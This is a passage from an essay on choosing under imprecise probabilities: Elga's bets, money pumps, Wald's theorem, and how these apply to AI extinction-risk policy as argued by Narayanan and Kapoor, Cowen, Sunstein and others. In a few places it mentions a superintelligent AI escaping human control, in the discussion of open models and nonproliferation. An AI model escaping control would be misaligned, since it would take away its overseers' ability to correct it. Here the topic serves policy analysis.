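Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options whose probabilities all members agree on. They prove that the group's probability must then be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and its utility a weighted combination of their utilities. So a group can be coherent without a dictator if it will overrule members who agree for contradictory reasons, which in the case of the two officials would mean having to adopt a policy that both voted against.

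The reply shows that a group can have a probability, but it does not show what any government's probability is. That depends on how much weight each official's probability gets and on the rule for combining them. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that if a group must also revise its beliefs correctly as evidence arrives, it has to combine them with a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. With equal weights, the officials' 1% and 0.01% give about 0.1% instead of 0.505%.

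Most legislatures vote on one bill at a time, and different members can decide each vote. A legislature might pass one AI law that is worth passing only if the risk of extinction is above 1%, and reject another that would be worth passing at 0.1%, even though every member voted consistently with their own probability estimate and values. No single probability would then fit both decisions.

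## Whether choosing without a single probability leads to avoidable losses

A legislature may waste money if it passes an AI law with a break-even probability of 1% and rejects another with a break-even probability of 0.1%. If each law would remove a tenth of the extinction risk and extinction would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, the first law costs $3.3 trillion and the second $330 billion. The legislature could have bought the same protection for about $3 trillion less by passing only the second law, whatever the true probability of extinction.

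Someone who uses the same probability for both decisions can't make this mistake. Defenders of the coherence argument say that people who won't settle on one probability risk making it. De Finetti's Dutch book argument can't show this, because people with separate prices for buying and selling never accept bets that together guarantee a loss. More recent arguments concern people who make several choices in a row and may turn down a certain gain or abandon their own plans.

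### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga gives the best-known of these arguments in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has a good basis for a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers would say that a reasonable person's probability covers a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga denies that a perfectly rational person could have such a range.

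He offers the person two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. The person knows both bets are coming, learns nothing new about H between them, and values money in proportion to its amount.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

If p is the probability of H, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 40%. At least one of the bets therefore has a positive expected value whatever p is. Someone who is confident that H is true, or that it is false, may reasonably take only one bet, but nobody should refuse both, because taking both guarantees $5.

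For a person with a range of 10% to 80%, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. If they may decline any bet that has a negative expected value at some probability in their range, they may decline both. Cedric Smith's theory of separate buying and selling prices gives the same result. Bet A amounts to selling, for $15, a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, and bet B amounts to buying that ticket for $10. The person would sell only above $20 and buy only below $2.50, so they decline both bets.

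Refusing both bets is less harmful than accepting a Dutch book, because the person ends up with what they started with and only misses a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose theory permits both refusals, accepted this consequence. He thought that people have no duty to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga finds that implausible but admits that he has no further argument against it.

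Elga argues that a rational person must have a precise probability, but he doesn't claim that the evidence determines which one. Even if he is right, the evidence on AI might permit one person to put the probability of extinction at 0.01% and another to put it at 1%. People who decline to give a number would need to have one to be rational, but they could still deny that anyone else should rely on it.

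### Replies to Elga

A person could avoid refusing both bets by always using the middle of their range, 45%, which would lead them to take both. But they would then be willing to pay exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and Elga asks why evidence that can't justify a precise probability should justify a precise price. He also considers whether choices narrow a person's range, so that refusing bet A leaves them with a range of 60% to 80% and they then accept bet B. On that view, people who put on a raincoat should become more confident that it will rain, even though their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

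A more natural reply is that the person should plan ahead, resolving to take bet B if they refuse bet A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for H. If someone offers her only bet B, she can rationally refuse it. If she has already refused bet A, she faces the same two options with the same payoffs, so he thinks refusing bet B can't be irrational only when she has refused bet A first. If breaking a plan costs her nothing, she has no reason to keep it. Defenders of "resolute choice" answer that people who keep to their plans do better by their own standards.

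The objection about Sally applies only after she has refused bet A, and she can see the problem before then. Taking both bets is better than refusing both at every probability in her range. If she takes bet A, she can't end up refusing both, whatever she does about bet B. She may value bet A differently when she knows that bet B will follow, which is reasonable because a later opportunity can change what an earlier one is worth.

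Elga came to accept this for the maxmin rule, under which a person judges each act by the least favorable probability in their set. He had originally written that followers of the rule might refuse both bets, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws the claim and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. With a range of 10% to 80%, a person can reason backwards from the second bet. If they have taken bet A, they will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while bet A alone has a worst-case expected value of −$5. If they have refused bet A, they will refuse bet B too, because its worst-case expected value is −$7.50. Their first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so they take bet A.

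In Bewley's theory, people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better at every probability. Someone who follows this rule will refuse both bets if they consider each one separately. If they compare whole plans instead, they will see that at every probability, taking both bets is better than doing nothing. They will adopt that plan and then keep to it because it has become their status quo.

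Other philosophers reject Elga's premises more broadly. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that someone can evade the argument by treating an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. At every precise probability between 10% and 80%, at least one of the bets is worth taking, so it could be definitely true that a person should take one of them, even if it is not definite which.

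Elga's argument shows that people with a range of probabilities can lose out if they judge each choice in isolation, but not that they have to judge choices that way.

### When evidence widens the range

New evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen it, an effect that philosophers call dilation. Suppose a person's range for H is again 10% to 80%, and someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with H, so the person's probability for heads is exactly 50%. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether H is true then says whether the two "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and H is true, or it landed tails and H is false.

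If the probability of H is p, heads and a match occur together with probability p/2. A match of either kind has probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. The probability of heads given a match is therefore

(p/2) / (1/2) = p,

and the probability of heads given no match is 1 − p. If the friend reports a match, the person's 50% for heads becomes 10% to 80%, and if not, it becomes 20% to 90%. They know in advance that either answer will replace a precise probability with a wide range.

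Someone who follows the maxmin rule without looking ahead can lose money because of this. They will pay $49 before the friend speaks for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, since it is worth $50 to them. They then value the ticket at $10 after a match and $20 after a mismatch. If a dealer offers $25 for it, they sell in either case, for a sure loss of $24 whatever the coin and H turn out to be. A person with a single probability of 10% for H would avoid this sure loss, because they would sell after a match, when the ticket is worth $10 to them, and keep it after a mismatch, when it is worth $90.

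The person suffers this loss only if they follow the maxmin rule, update every probability in their set, and fail to foresee their own reaction. Someone who follows Bewley's theory avoids it, because after either answer the ticket might still be worth $80 or more. Selling for $25 is not better at every probability, so they keep the ticket.

Someone who does foresee their reaction faces a different problem. If they already own the ticket and know they will sell it for $25 once the friend has spoken, they would pay up to $25 to stop the friend from speaking. Elga notes in his errata that this is a known consequence of the maxmin rule, which sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

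### Reversing plans and refusing information

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein consider such behavior a reason to reject the whole approach. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone has explained what it involves. Ellsberg's subjects may stand by their choices when they look only at the urn, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein want them to consider what the same preferences would lead them to do over time.

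Their examples are easy to adapt to Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, where bet 3 pays $100 on red or yellow and bet 4 pays $100 on black or yellow. A person who follows the maxmin rule and allows for every possible mix of black and yellow values bet 3 at $33.33 and bet 4 at $66.67, and so chooses bet 4. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow and are allowed to switch, they switch to bet 3. Bet 4 now wins only on black, which might have a probability of zero, while bet 3 wins only on red, which has a probability of at least 1/3.

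This change of mind can cost them money. Suppose they can either take bet 3 for free or pay $1 to learn whether the ball is yellow and then choose between bets 3 and 4. If they don't expect to change their mind, they pay the $1 because they intend to choose bet 4. But if they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they choose bet 3 instead, and if it is yellow, both bets pay $100. Whatever the color, they end up with $1 less than if they had taken bet 3 at the start.

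A person who foresees the switch can protect themselves by taking bet 4 without learning anything about the ball. They would even pay up to about $33, the difference between what the two bets are worth to them, to avoid learning it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician should be embarrassed to prefer not to look at the available data. Aversion to information seems especially odd here because people introduced these theories to represent a lack of it.

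The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff suggest that people should instead update their beliefs in whatever way keeps them to their original plan, even if that means discarding some of the probabilities in their set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs would then depend on more than evidence. Suppose a person can pay $30 to add a $100 prize on yellow, and will later choose between betting on red and betting on black if the ball isn't yellow. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's proposal, they choose black if they paid and red if they didn't. Once yellow is ruled out, the two situations differ only in whether the person has already spent $30, which is a sunk cost of the kind economics students learn to ignore.

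Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that none of this is a surprise. A theory of choice could allow every possible attitude to unknown odds, have people choose by looking only at what may still happen (consequentialism), and guarantee that they carry out the plans they thought best at the start (dynamic consistency). Siniscalchi shows that a theory can fully satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three, because consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle and Savage's rule for updating. He agrees that people who fail to foresee their own reversals are irrational.

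Siniscalchi thinks that Al-Najjar and Weinstein misdescribe the person who refuses information. By taking bet 4 without learning about the ball, that person gives up information in exchange for a way to commit to bet 4. If they could commit in some other way, information would never harm them, since they could always ignore it. Siniscalchi compares them to smokers who throw away their cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this comparison and rejected it, arguing that people can change how they think about an urn but can't reason away a nicotine craving, which has a physical cause. Siniscalchi answers that if someone has thought it over and still has the same preferences, the critics are only expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency.

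The dispute is about whether a plan is available to a person who knows they won't carry it out. Someone who pays $10 to avoid hearing about the ball ends up $10 poorer, whatever its color, than if they had listened and kept bet 4. If they could have kept the bet, this loss was avoidable and foresight didn't prevent it. Otherwise, paying was the best option they had. It is hard to see what would prevent an adult from keeping a bet, so the charge of avoidable loss has some force against the maxmin rule. A government is different, because a later legislature with its own opinions may well abandon the plan.

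Siniscalchi is less comfortable with Hanany and Klibanoff's solution, because a person could receive the same information in two situations and perceive different amounts of ambiguity. Hill (2020) argues that dynamic consistency only appears to conflict with theories of ambiguity, because economists have stated the principle wrongly. He argues that a better statement removes the conflict, along with the main objection to using these theories to guide policy. Al-Najjar and Weinstein limit their criticism to theories that keep completeness, and explicitly exclude Bewley's.

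### The money pump for incomplete preferences

People who lack some preferences face an objection of their own. Suppose a person puts the probability of a catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 20%, and a ticket pays $1,000 if the catastrophe happens. The ticket is worth $10 at one end of the range and $200 at the other. The person can't rank the ticket against either $100 or $101 in cash, though they prefer $101 to $100.

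A dealer first offers them the ticket for their $101, then offers $100 for the ticket. They have no preference against either swap, so they may accept both, which loses them a dollar for certain. The dealer can then offer the ticket for their $100, then $99 for the ticket, and so on, until the cash falls below $10 and is worth less to them than the ticket at every probability.

The preferences of the person with the ticket permit each of these swaps but don't require any. In the usual money pump, a person pays for each trade because they want it, but the person with the ticket has no such motive. Under Bewley's assumption of inertia, they keep their $101 and never trade.

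In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson nevertheless defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, with arguments of this kind. A defender of the argument can say that preferences are defective if someone can follow them at every step and end up with a sure loss, even if that person might have been lucky enough to refuse a trade. This reply fails if the person can avoid the loss by remembering what they have given up, and Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a separate chapter.

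The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes the opposite view in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He was writing for AI safety researchers who believed that theorems prove that any agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing strategies worse than others available to it. He argues that no such theorems exist. A result such as Savage's shows how people choose if they satisfy certain axioms, but it doesn't show what happens to people who don't. Thornley also points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems either, because they need substantive assumptions that may be false.

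Thornley doubts the assumption that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still open. Someone who rejects it can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they gave up $101 for the ticket, they would not then exchange it for $100. This lets them keep their incomplete preferences without being money-pumped. The policy has the drawback that Elga identified in Sally's case. A person who received the ticket as a gift could sell it for $100, while a person who swapped $101 for it could not, although both now hold the same ticket and have the same offer.

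That drawback seems small. People often consider what they have turned down when deciding what to do next, and here the habit saves them money. Economists object to considering sunk costs because it leads to worse results, which this policy does not do.

One of Thornley's readers objected that if an agent can't compare two goods, an opponent could swap them in whichever direction completed the money pump, and the agent would have no reason to refuse. But an agent can decline a trade without preferring what it has, as long as it doesn't prefer what it is offered. Another reader thought completeness was reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a highly capable system that lacked it.

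People seem to have incomplete preferences in practice. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed an experiment in which certain choices would reveal that a person could not rank the alternatives. Even flexible theories that assume complete preferences often could not explain the choices that were incompatible with expected utility. This is evidence that being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, though it can't settle whether people ought to be able to rank everything.

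Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions that affect the far future, has recently used imprecise probabilities to reach a much more drastic conclusion. He considers a precise probability arbitrary when the evidence doesn't favor it over nearby values. People are also unaware of many ways their actions could affect the distant future, so he thinks any honest estimate of an action's total effect must range from very good to very bad. If that is true of every alternative, someone who wants to benefit everyone impartially has no reason to prefer any action to another.

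*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post summarising Elga's paper of the same name, is too quick to dismiss this kind of argument for relying on imprecise probabilities. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's view can still take Elga's $5, which is better than nothing whatever the probability. Even if Elga is right that people need precise probabilities, he allows more than one on the same evidence. A person could then choose a probability that favors almost any action, so DiGiovanni's worry that the choice is arbitrary would largely remain.

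### Wald's complete class theorem

One theorem does connect avoidable losses with probabilities. Abraham Wald studied decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A rule has an expected loss in each state of the world, and it dominates another rule if its expected loss is never higher and is lower in at least one state. Wald called a rule a "Bayes solution" if it minimizes overall expected loss under some probability distribution over the states.

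Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state. *Abraham Wald* (Bayesian Statistics) describes a more general version, in which every undominated rule is either a Bayes solution or a limit of Bayes solutions. So a person who wants to avoid dominated rules loses nothing by choosing as if they had some probability.

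Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 49 white balls and 51 black, and the other contains white and black balls in unknown proportions. A person can bet on white from the known urn or on either color from the unknown urn, for the same prize. Someone who follows the maxmin rule and allows for every mixture chooses the known urn, with its 49% chance. No single probability for the unknown urn supports that choice, because any such probability gives either white or black at least a 50% chance.

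Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that a person can do better by tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on from the unknown urn, because their chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. Choosing the known urn is therefore a mistake, though it lowers the chance of a prize by one percentage point rather than causing a certain loss of money. If the coin toss is one of the options the person compares under the maxmin rule, they will choose it. An observer could then explain their choice by saying that they think white and black equally likely. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even if their preferences violate Savage's axioms.

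Planning ahead can sometimes replace the coin. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if H is true will go on sale at either $0.40 or $0.60, with equal chances, and the price says nothing about H. A person with a range of 10% to 80% who waits to see the price will neither buy nor sell. But they could leave instructions to buy at $0.40 and sell at $0.60. If v is what the ticket turns out to be worth, their expected gain is

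½ × (v − 0.40) + ½ × (0.60 − v) = 0.10,

whether v is $1 or nothing. The maxmin rule recommends leaving the instructions, and so does a single probability of 50%. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a much more general version of this result for financial markets. When traders can place such orders, theories of ambiguity aversion can't explain any behavior that expected utility can't also explain.

A series of separate choices, however, can lead to an avoidable loss. Suppose a person faces both of Ellsberg's choices, with all the bets on the same ball. They pay $1 extra for bet 1 (on red) instead of bet 2 (on black), and $1 extra for bet 4 instead of bet 3. No single probability fits both choices. Bets 1 and 4 together pay exactly $100 whatever the color, and so do bets 2 and 3. After the $2 in extra payments, the person is certain to have $98, but would have had $100 with bets 2 and 3.

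This is a sure loss, but as in Elga's example, people can avoid it by considering the two choices together. They will then see that both pairs guarantee $100 and won't pay for either. Kuzmics (2014), in *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty*, shows more generally that if people can randomise over everything an experiment offers, any collection of choices that is best by their own preferences would also be best for someone who satisfies Savage's axioms. An observer will therefore find a pattern that fits no odds only if people make their choices separately or can't randomise.

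Wald's theorem assumes that people can list the possible states and know how each option would turn out in each one. Those who see AI extinction as a case of Knightian uncertainty often deny that anyone can do this. Where it is possible, the theorem requires only that a person's choices fit some probability, and it gives no reason to prefer one probability to another. The legislature that paid $3.3 trillion for protection it could have had for $330 billion made choices that fit no probability. Rejecting both laws would have fit a probability of 0.01%, passing only the cheaper one would have fit 0.5%, and passing both would have fit 10%.

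## What AI policy follows when the probability is left open

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably estimate the probability of AI extinction, and they want governments to avoid restricting AI development. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the future of AI is unpredictable, and concluded that society should press ahead with AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that the probability may be unknowable, and thinks this can justify strong precautions. These writers are similarly uncertain, so their differences over policy must come from other assumptions.

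### Three policies and a range of probabilities

Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units, and a government's advisers can say only that p, the probability of extinction if the government does nothing, is between 0.01% and 10%. The government has two other options. Resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, causes a loss of 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk. Restriction, such as licensing or banning the most capable systems, causes a loss of 10 units and removes half of the risk. The expected losses are then 1,000p for doing nothing, 1 + 900p for resilience and 10 + 500p for restriction.

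A government that used a single probability of AI extinction would do nothing if that probability were below 1%, choose resilience if it were between 1% and 2.25%, and choose restriction if it were above 2.25%. Each policy is therefore best for some probabilities in the range.

| Policy | Expected loss at 0.01% | Expected loss at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 100 | 40 |
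| Resilience | 1.09 | 91 | 31 |
| Restriction | 10.05 | 60 | 9.95 |

The maxmin rule compares the policies at their least favorable probability, which is 10% for each of them, and selects restriction. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, measures each policy's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best policy available, and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. At 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss 40 units higher than restriction, so its regret is 40. At 0.01%, restriction has an expected loss 9.95 units higher than doing nothing. This rule also selects restriction. Under Bewley's theory, the government would continue to do nothing, because neither alternative is better at every probability in the range.

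These calculations assume that each policy's effect is known. Suppose instead that restriction might multiply the risk by anything from 0.5 to 1.5, perhaps because it could drive development to less careful countries. At worst, it would raise a 10% risk to 15%, with an expected loss of 160. The maxmin rule then favors resilience, whose expected loss is at most 91. Minimax regret does too, because restriction's largest regret rises to 160 − 91 = 69, while resilience's stays at 31.

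The two rules differ in how much doubt about restriction they allow. The maxmin rule stops recommending restriction if it might remove less than 19% of the risk, even if restriction could never do harm. Minimax regret stops recommending it only if it might increase the risk by more than 12%.

Doubts about resilience can change the answer again. If resilience might multiply the risk by anything from 0.7 to 1.1, and the effect of restriction is still uncertain, both rules recommend doing nothing, which has a worst expected loss of 100 and a largest regret of 40. Doing nothing has an advantage in this comparison because p is defined as the risk when the government does nothing, so this option cannot raise it.

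All three versions used the same range for the probability of extinction and the same two rules. They differed only in their assumptions about what the policies would do. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein made a similar criticism of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. He argued that there are risks on every side, so a government that tried to guard against all of them would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all."

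### Robustness and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades while people remain in control. They reject cost-benefit analysis of AI risk, partly for the reasons they gave in 2024. They add that it is uncertain whether any given policy, including restriction, would help or harm, and by how much.

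Narayanan and Kapoor think this leaves policymakers with a dilemma. If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it may be safest to keep it in a few hands, where governments can watch it. If the main danger is that people will misuse AI or gain too much power through it, it may be safer to make it widely available. They doubt that a compromise would work, because measures against one danger can worsen the other. They admit that this applies to measures they like. Encouraging open-source AI, for example, would help society cope with ordinary risks, but could also let a superintelligence escape control.

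Narayanan and Kapoor prefer robust policies, meaning those that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. One such policy is to reduce the uncertainty. Governments could pay for research into how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, monitor failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful. They would also judge any AI policy partly by the evidence it produces. For example, open models make it easier for outsiders to study the risks, while closed models make it easier to monitor how people use them.

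The other main policy is resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their proposals for it "no regret" policies, because they should help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, requiring developers to be transparent, and building early warning systems. They list some other measures separately, including releasing open models and having several regulators compete, because these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now, they recommend pursuing these cautiously too, while preparing to change course.

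Those separate measures are not robust by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, since they could do great harm if superintelligence is possible. Recommending them makes sense only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, to justify the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgment of this sort when they aim to describe the "median outcome", since a median is the middle of a probability distribution, even though they write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities.

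No-regret policies are easier to defend. In the three-policy example, resilience is worse than doing nothing at a probability of 0.01%, because it costs 1 unit and lowers the expected loss from extinction by only 0.01. But better security for hospitals also protects them from attackers who don't use AI. If such side benefits are worth more than 0.99 units, resilience is better than doing nothing at every probability in the range. It would then be justified even under Bewley's theory, and officials wouldn't have to agree on a probability.

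That still leaves the question of whether to restrict AI as well. At a probability of 10%, resilience would leave an expected loss of about 90 units after side benefits, while restriction would leave 60. Doing both would cost 11 units and, if the effects combine, cut the risk to 45% of its original level, for an expected loss of about 55. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need another reason to reject restriction, such as its cost, its illegitimacy or its effect on resilience.

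### Whether limiting access makes AI more dangerous

Nonproliferation policies limit how many people and organisations can have powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that, with limited exceptions, these policies make AI risks worse in the long run.

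They argue that restricting access to advanced models could create several risks. If many products rely on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that depends on keeping models out of the wrong hands may be unprepared when someone steals one. Only researchers at a few companies would have enough access to study the most advanced systems. And developers who don't trust their users may let AI systems make more safety decisions themselves, which would give the systems more autonomy and access to sensitive data.

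These are good reasons to think that nonproliferation could backfire, but they don't meet the standard Narayanan and Kapoor set for forecasts of extinction, which was support from similar past cases or a precise theory. Windows worms are a fair comparison for cyberattacks, but they provide little evidence about whether limiting access would make people more likely to lose control of a superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that nonproliferation might help contain such an AI.

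They could reply that they are predicting only the direction of the effect, not its size. But when a policy has effects in both directions, the direction of the total depends on their sizes. Suppose restriction halves the part of the risk that comes from many groups having powerful AI, a, and doubles the part that comes from concentrating AI in a few companies, b. The total risk falls only if

a/2 + 2b < a + b,

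which means that a must be more than twice b. Nobody has records from which to estimate either one.

Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the weaker claim that nonproliferation *might* make catastrophic risks worse. This claim is much easier to support, since it requires only a plausible way for that to happen. But it is a decisive objection to nonproliferation only if advocates of restriction have to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on them in their argument about legitimacy.

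Their May 2026 essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute relies more on the claim that nonproliferation would be burdensome and ineffective. The essay is a reply to Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unexpected new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that countries could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They say AI has no such bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access might help in the short run. But to keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, governments would need increasing control over what people can publish and research.

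Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use those months to improve defences. They point out that automated tools have been better than humans at finding software flaws for years. Although teenagers could bring down major websites for a time, the tools ended up improving security because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

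This evidence is stronger because it comes from past attacks and defences that people have tried. But those attacks left survivors who could repair the damage and learn from it. Nobody recovers from extinction, so resilience can prevent it only by giving people time to act or by stopping a smaller disaster from growing. The figure used in the three-policy example, in which resilience removes a tenth of the risk, may therefore be too high. Governments may also fail to provide resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is poor at the coordination it requires, and has not yet acted even on measures that both sides of the debate support.

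### Englander's objection and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

In a comment on the 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how, if forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. He argued that uncertainty "cuts both ways", but didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI. He accepted that policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, but suggested that they should also be helpful if it is high.

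Resilience passes both tests in the three-policy example, as long as it has enough side benefits. Restriction fails the other test because at 0.01% it wastes nearly all of its 10 units. It passes Englander's only if it lowers the risk, so his test does not by itself justify restriction. Open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor, are harder to justify under his test because such models might be harmful in just the cases where the risk is high. Another reader thought the essay neglected the opposite problem, that halting AI development could be enormously costly.

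Cowen had drawn a bolder conclusion from uncertainty the year before. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argued that society should go ahead with AI. He wrote that nobody can foresee its long-term effects, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He suspected that people who argue about such scenarios at length become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together. He also supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it.

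Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which defines the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

Alexander then tries to find a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen might be relying on a base rate, because none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone. But someone could answer that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessors died out each time. Alternatively, Cowen might think extinction unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander replies that anyone can list a hundred things the aliens might do, including killing all humans,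 but that doesn't make extinction 1% likely, because the items on the list need not be equally likely or specific.

Alexander is right that ignorance can't make extinction improbable. Cowen may be correct that each specific scenario is unlikely, but extinction could happen in many ways, and a hundred separate scenarios with a 0.1% probability each would add up to 10%. Alexander's estimate at the time was 33%.

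Cowen's better argument is that nobody can choose to keep things as they are. He thinks most Americans have spent their lives in an unusual period of safety and slow technological change, and that this period is ending whatever they do about AI. If the United States holds back, China may develop the technology instead. This argument can hold even if extinction is likely, but only if holding back would do little to reduce the danger, which is another claim about the effects of a policy.

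His argument also exposes a difficulty in applying Bewley's theory to AI. People have to know what the status quo is before they can keep it, and the theory doesn't determine whether it is the present law, under which companies may build ever more capable systems, or the present world, in which nobody has yet built a superintelligent one. A government that starts from the present law will leave companies alone unless restriction is better at every probability. One that starts from the present world will stop them unless going ahead is better at every probability.

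### Sunstein on avoiding the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. But he allows that it may make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that regulators may face with AI and other new dangers. Sometimes they face bounded uncertainty, meaning that they can set limits on a rule's benefits but don't know how likely the values between those limits are. The limits alone may be enough to justify a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it. Under pure uncertainty, they have no useful limits.

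For those cases, Sunstein draws on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. They hold that people can reasonably guard against the worst case when they don't know the probabilities, could hardly accept the worst outcome, and care little about what they might gain by taking the chance. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

AI may meet Rawls's conditions for the maximin rule on probabilities and terrible outcomes, but people care a great deal about what they could gain from it. Sunstein accepts that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. He warns that a country that paid to remove every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to spend on serious dangers that are 90% likely. He also notes that earlier writers recommended the rule for nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that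 now look badly out of date. He still concludes that strong protective measures against AI are reasonable if its probability of causing a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise.

Under the maximin rule, the best choice in the three-policy example is to do nothing. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, this rule compares the worst outcomes without using probabilities. Extinction is still possible under every policy, so the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 units if the government does nothing, 1,001 with resilience and 1,010 with restriction. Restriction would be the best choice only if it removed the danger completely. Anyone who favors a policy because it makes extinction less likely has to make some judgment about likelihood.

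Sunstein agrees that an observer can infer subjective probabilities from people's choices, but adds that the same is true of his two Labrador retrievers, who make decisions about cars and strangers. An inferred probability does not show how likely the danger is. He also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's view that people are not rationally required to act on such a probability. This is a good reply to anyone who treats implied odds as evidence about AI, but it is less effective against Savage, who required only that a person's choices fit some probability, not that the probability be objective.

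### Planning for many scenarios

Some researchers avoid choosing between these rules by testing policies against many possible futures and looking for ones that do reasonably well in most of them. Their field is called decision making under deep uncertainty. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the approach for AI, arguing that people who can't agree on probabilities can still say what they would do if a particular event happened. He proposes a register in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file such plans in advance. But he doesn't abandon probabilities altogether, and writes that preventive measures still dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk.

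Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give an example of what can go wrong when governments plan for the most likely danger. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, such as the one that causes Covid-19.

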